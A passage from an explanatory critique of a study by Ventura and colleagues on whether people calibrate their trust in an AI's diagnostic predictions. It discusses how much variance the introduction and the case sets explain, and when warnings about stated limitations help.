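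The researchers measured how far each person's average ratings were from the AI's actual performance on the cases that person saw. The introduction explained only about 3% of the variation in this gap. The group that learned about the weakness differed significantly from the group without examples on some measures of performance but not others. People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

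By contrast, the set of cases people saw explained 31% of the variation for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing. But the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would differ between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. The sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests people noticed much less than the larger figures imply.

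Participants rated the AI but made no diagnoses, so we cannot calculate y or x for a stated limitation. A warning about blurred pictures could help people who can tell when a picture is blurred. Without such a clue, they have no reason to doubt one prediction more than another, and doubting every prediction equally helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.
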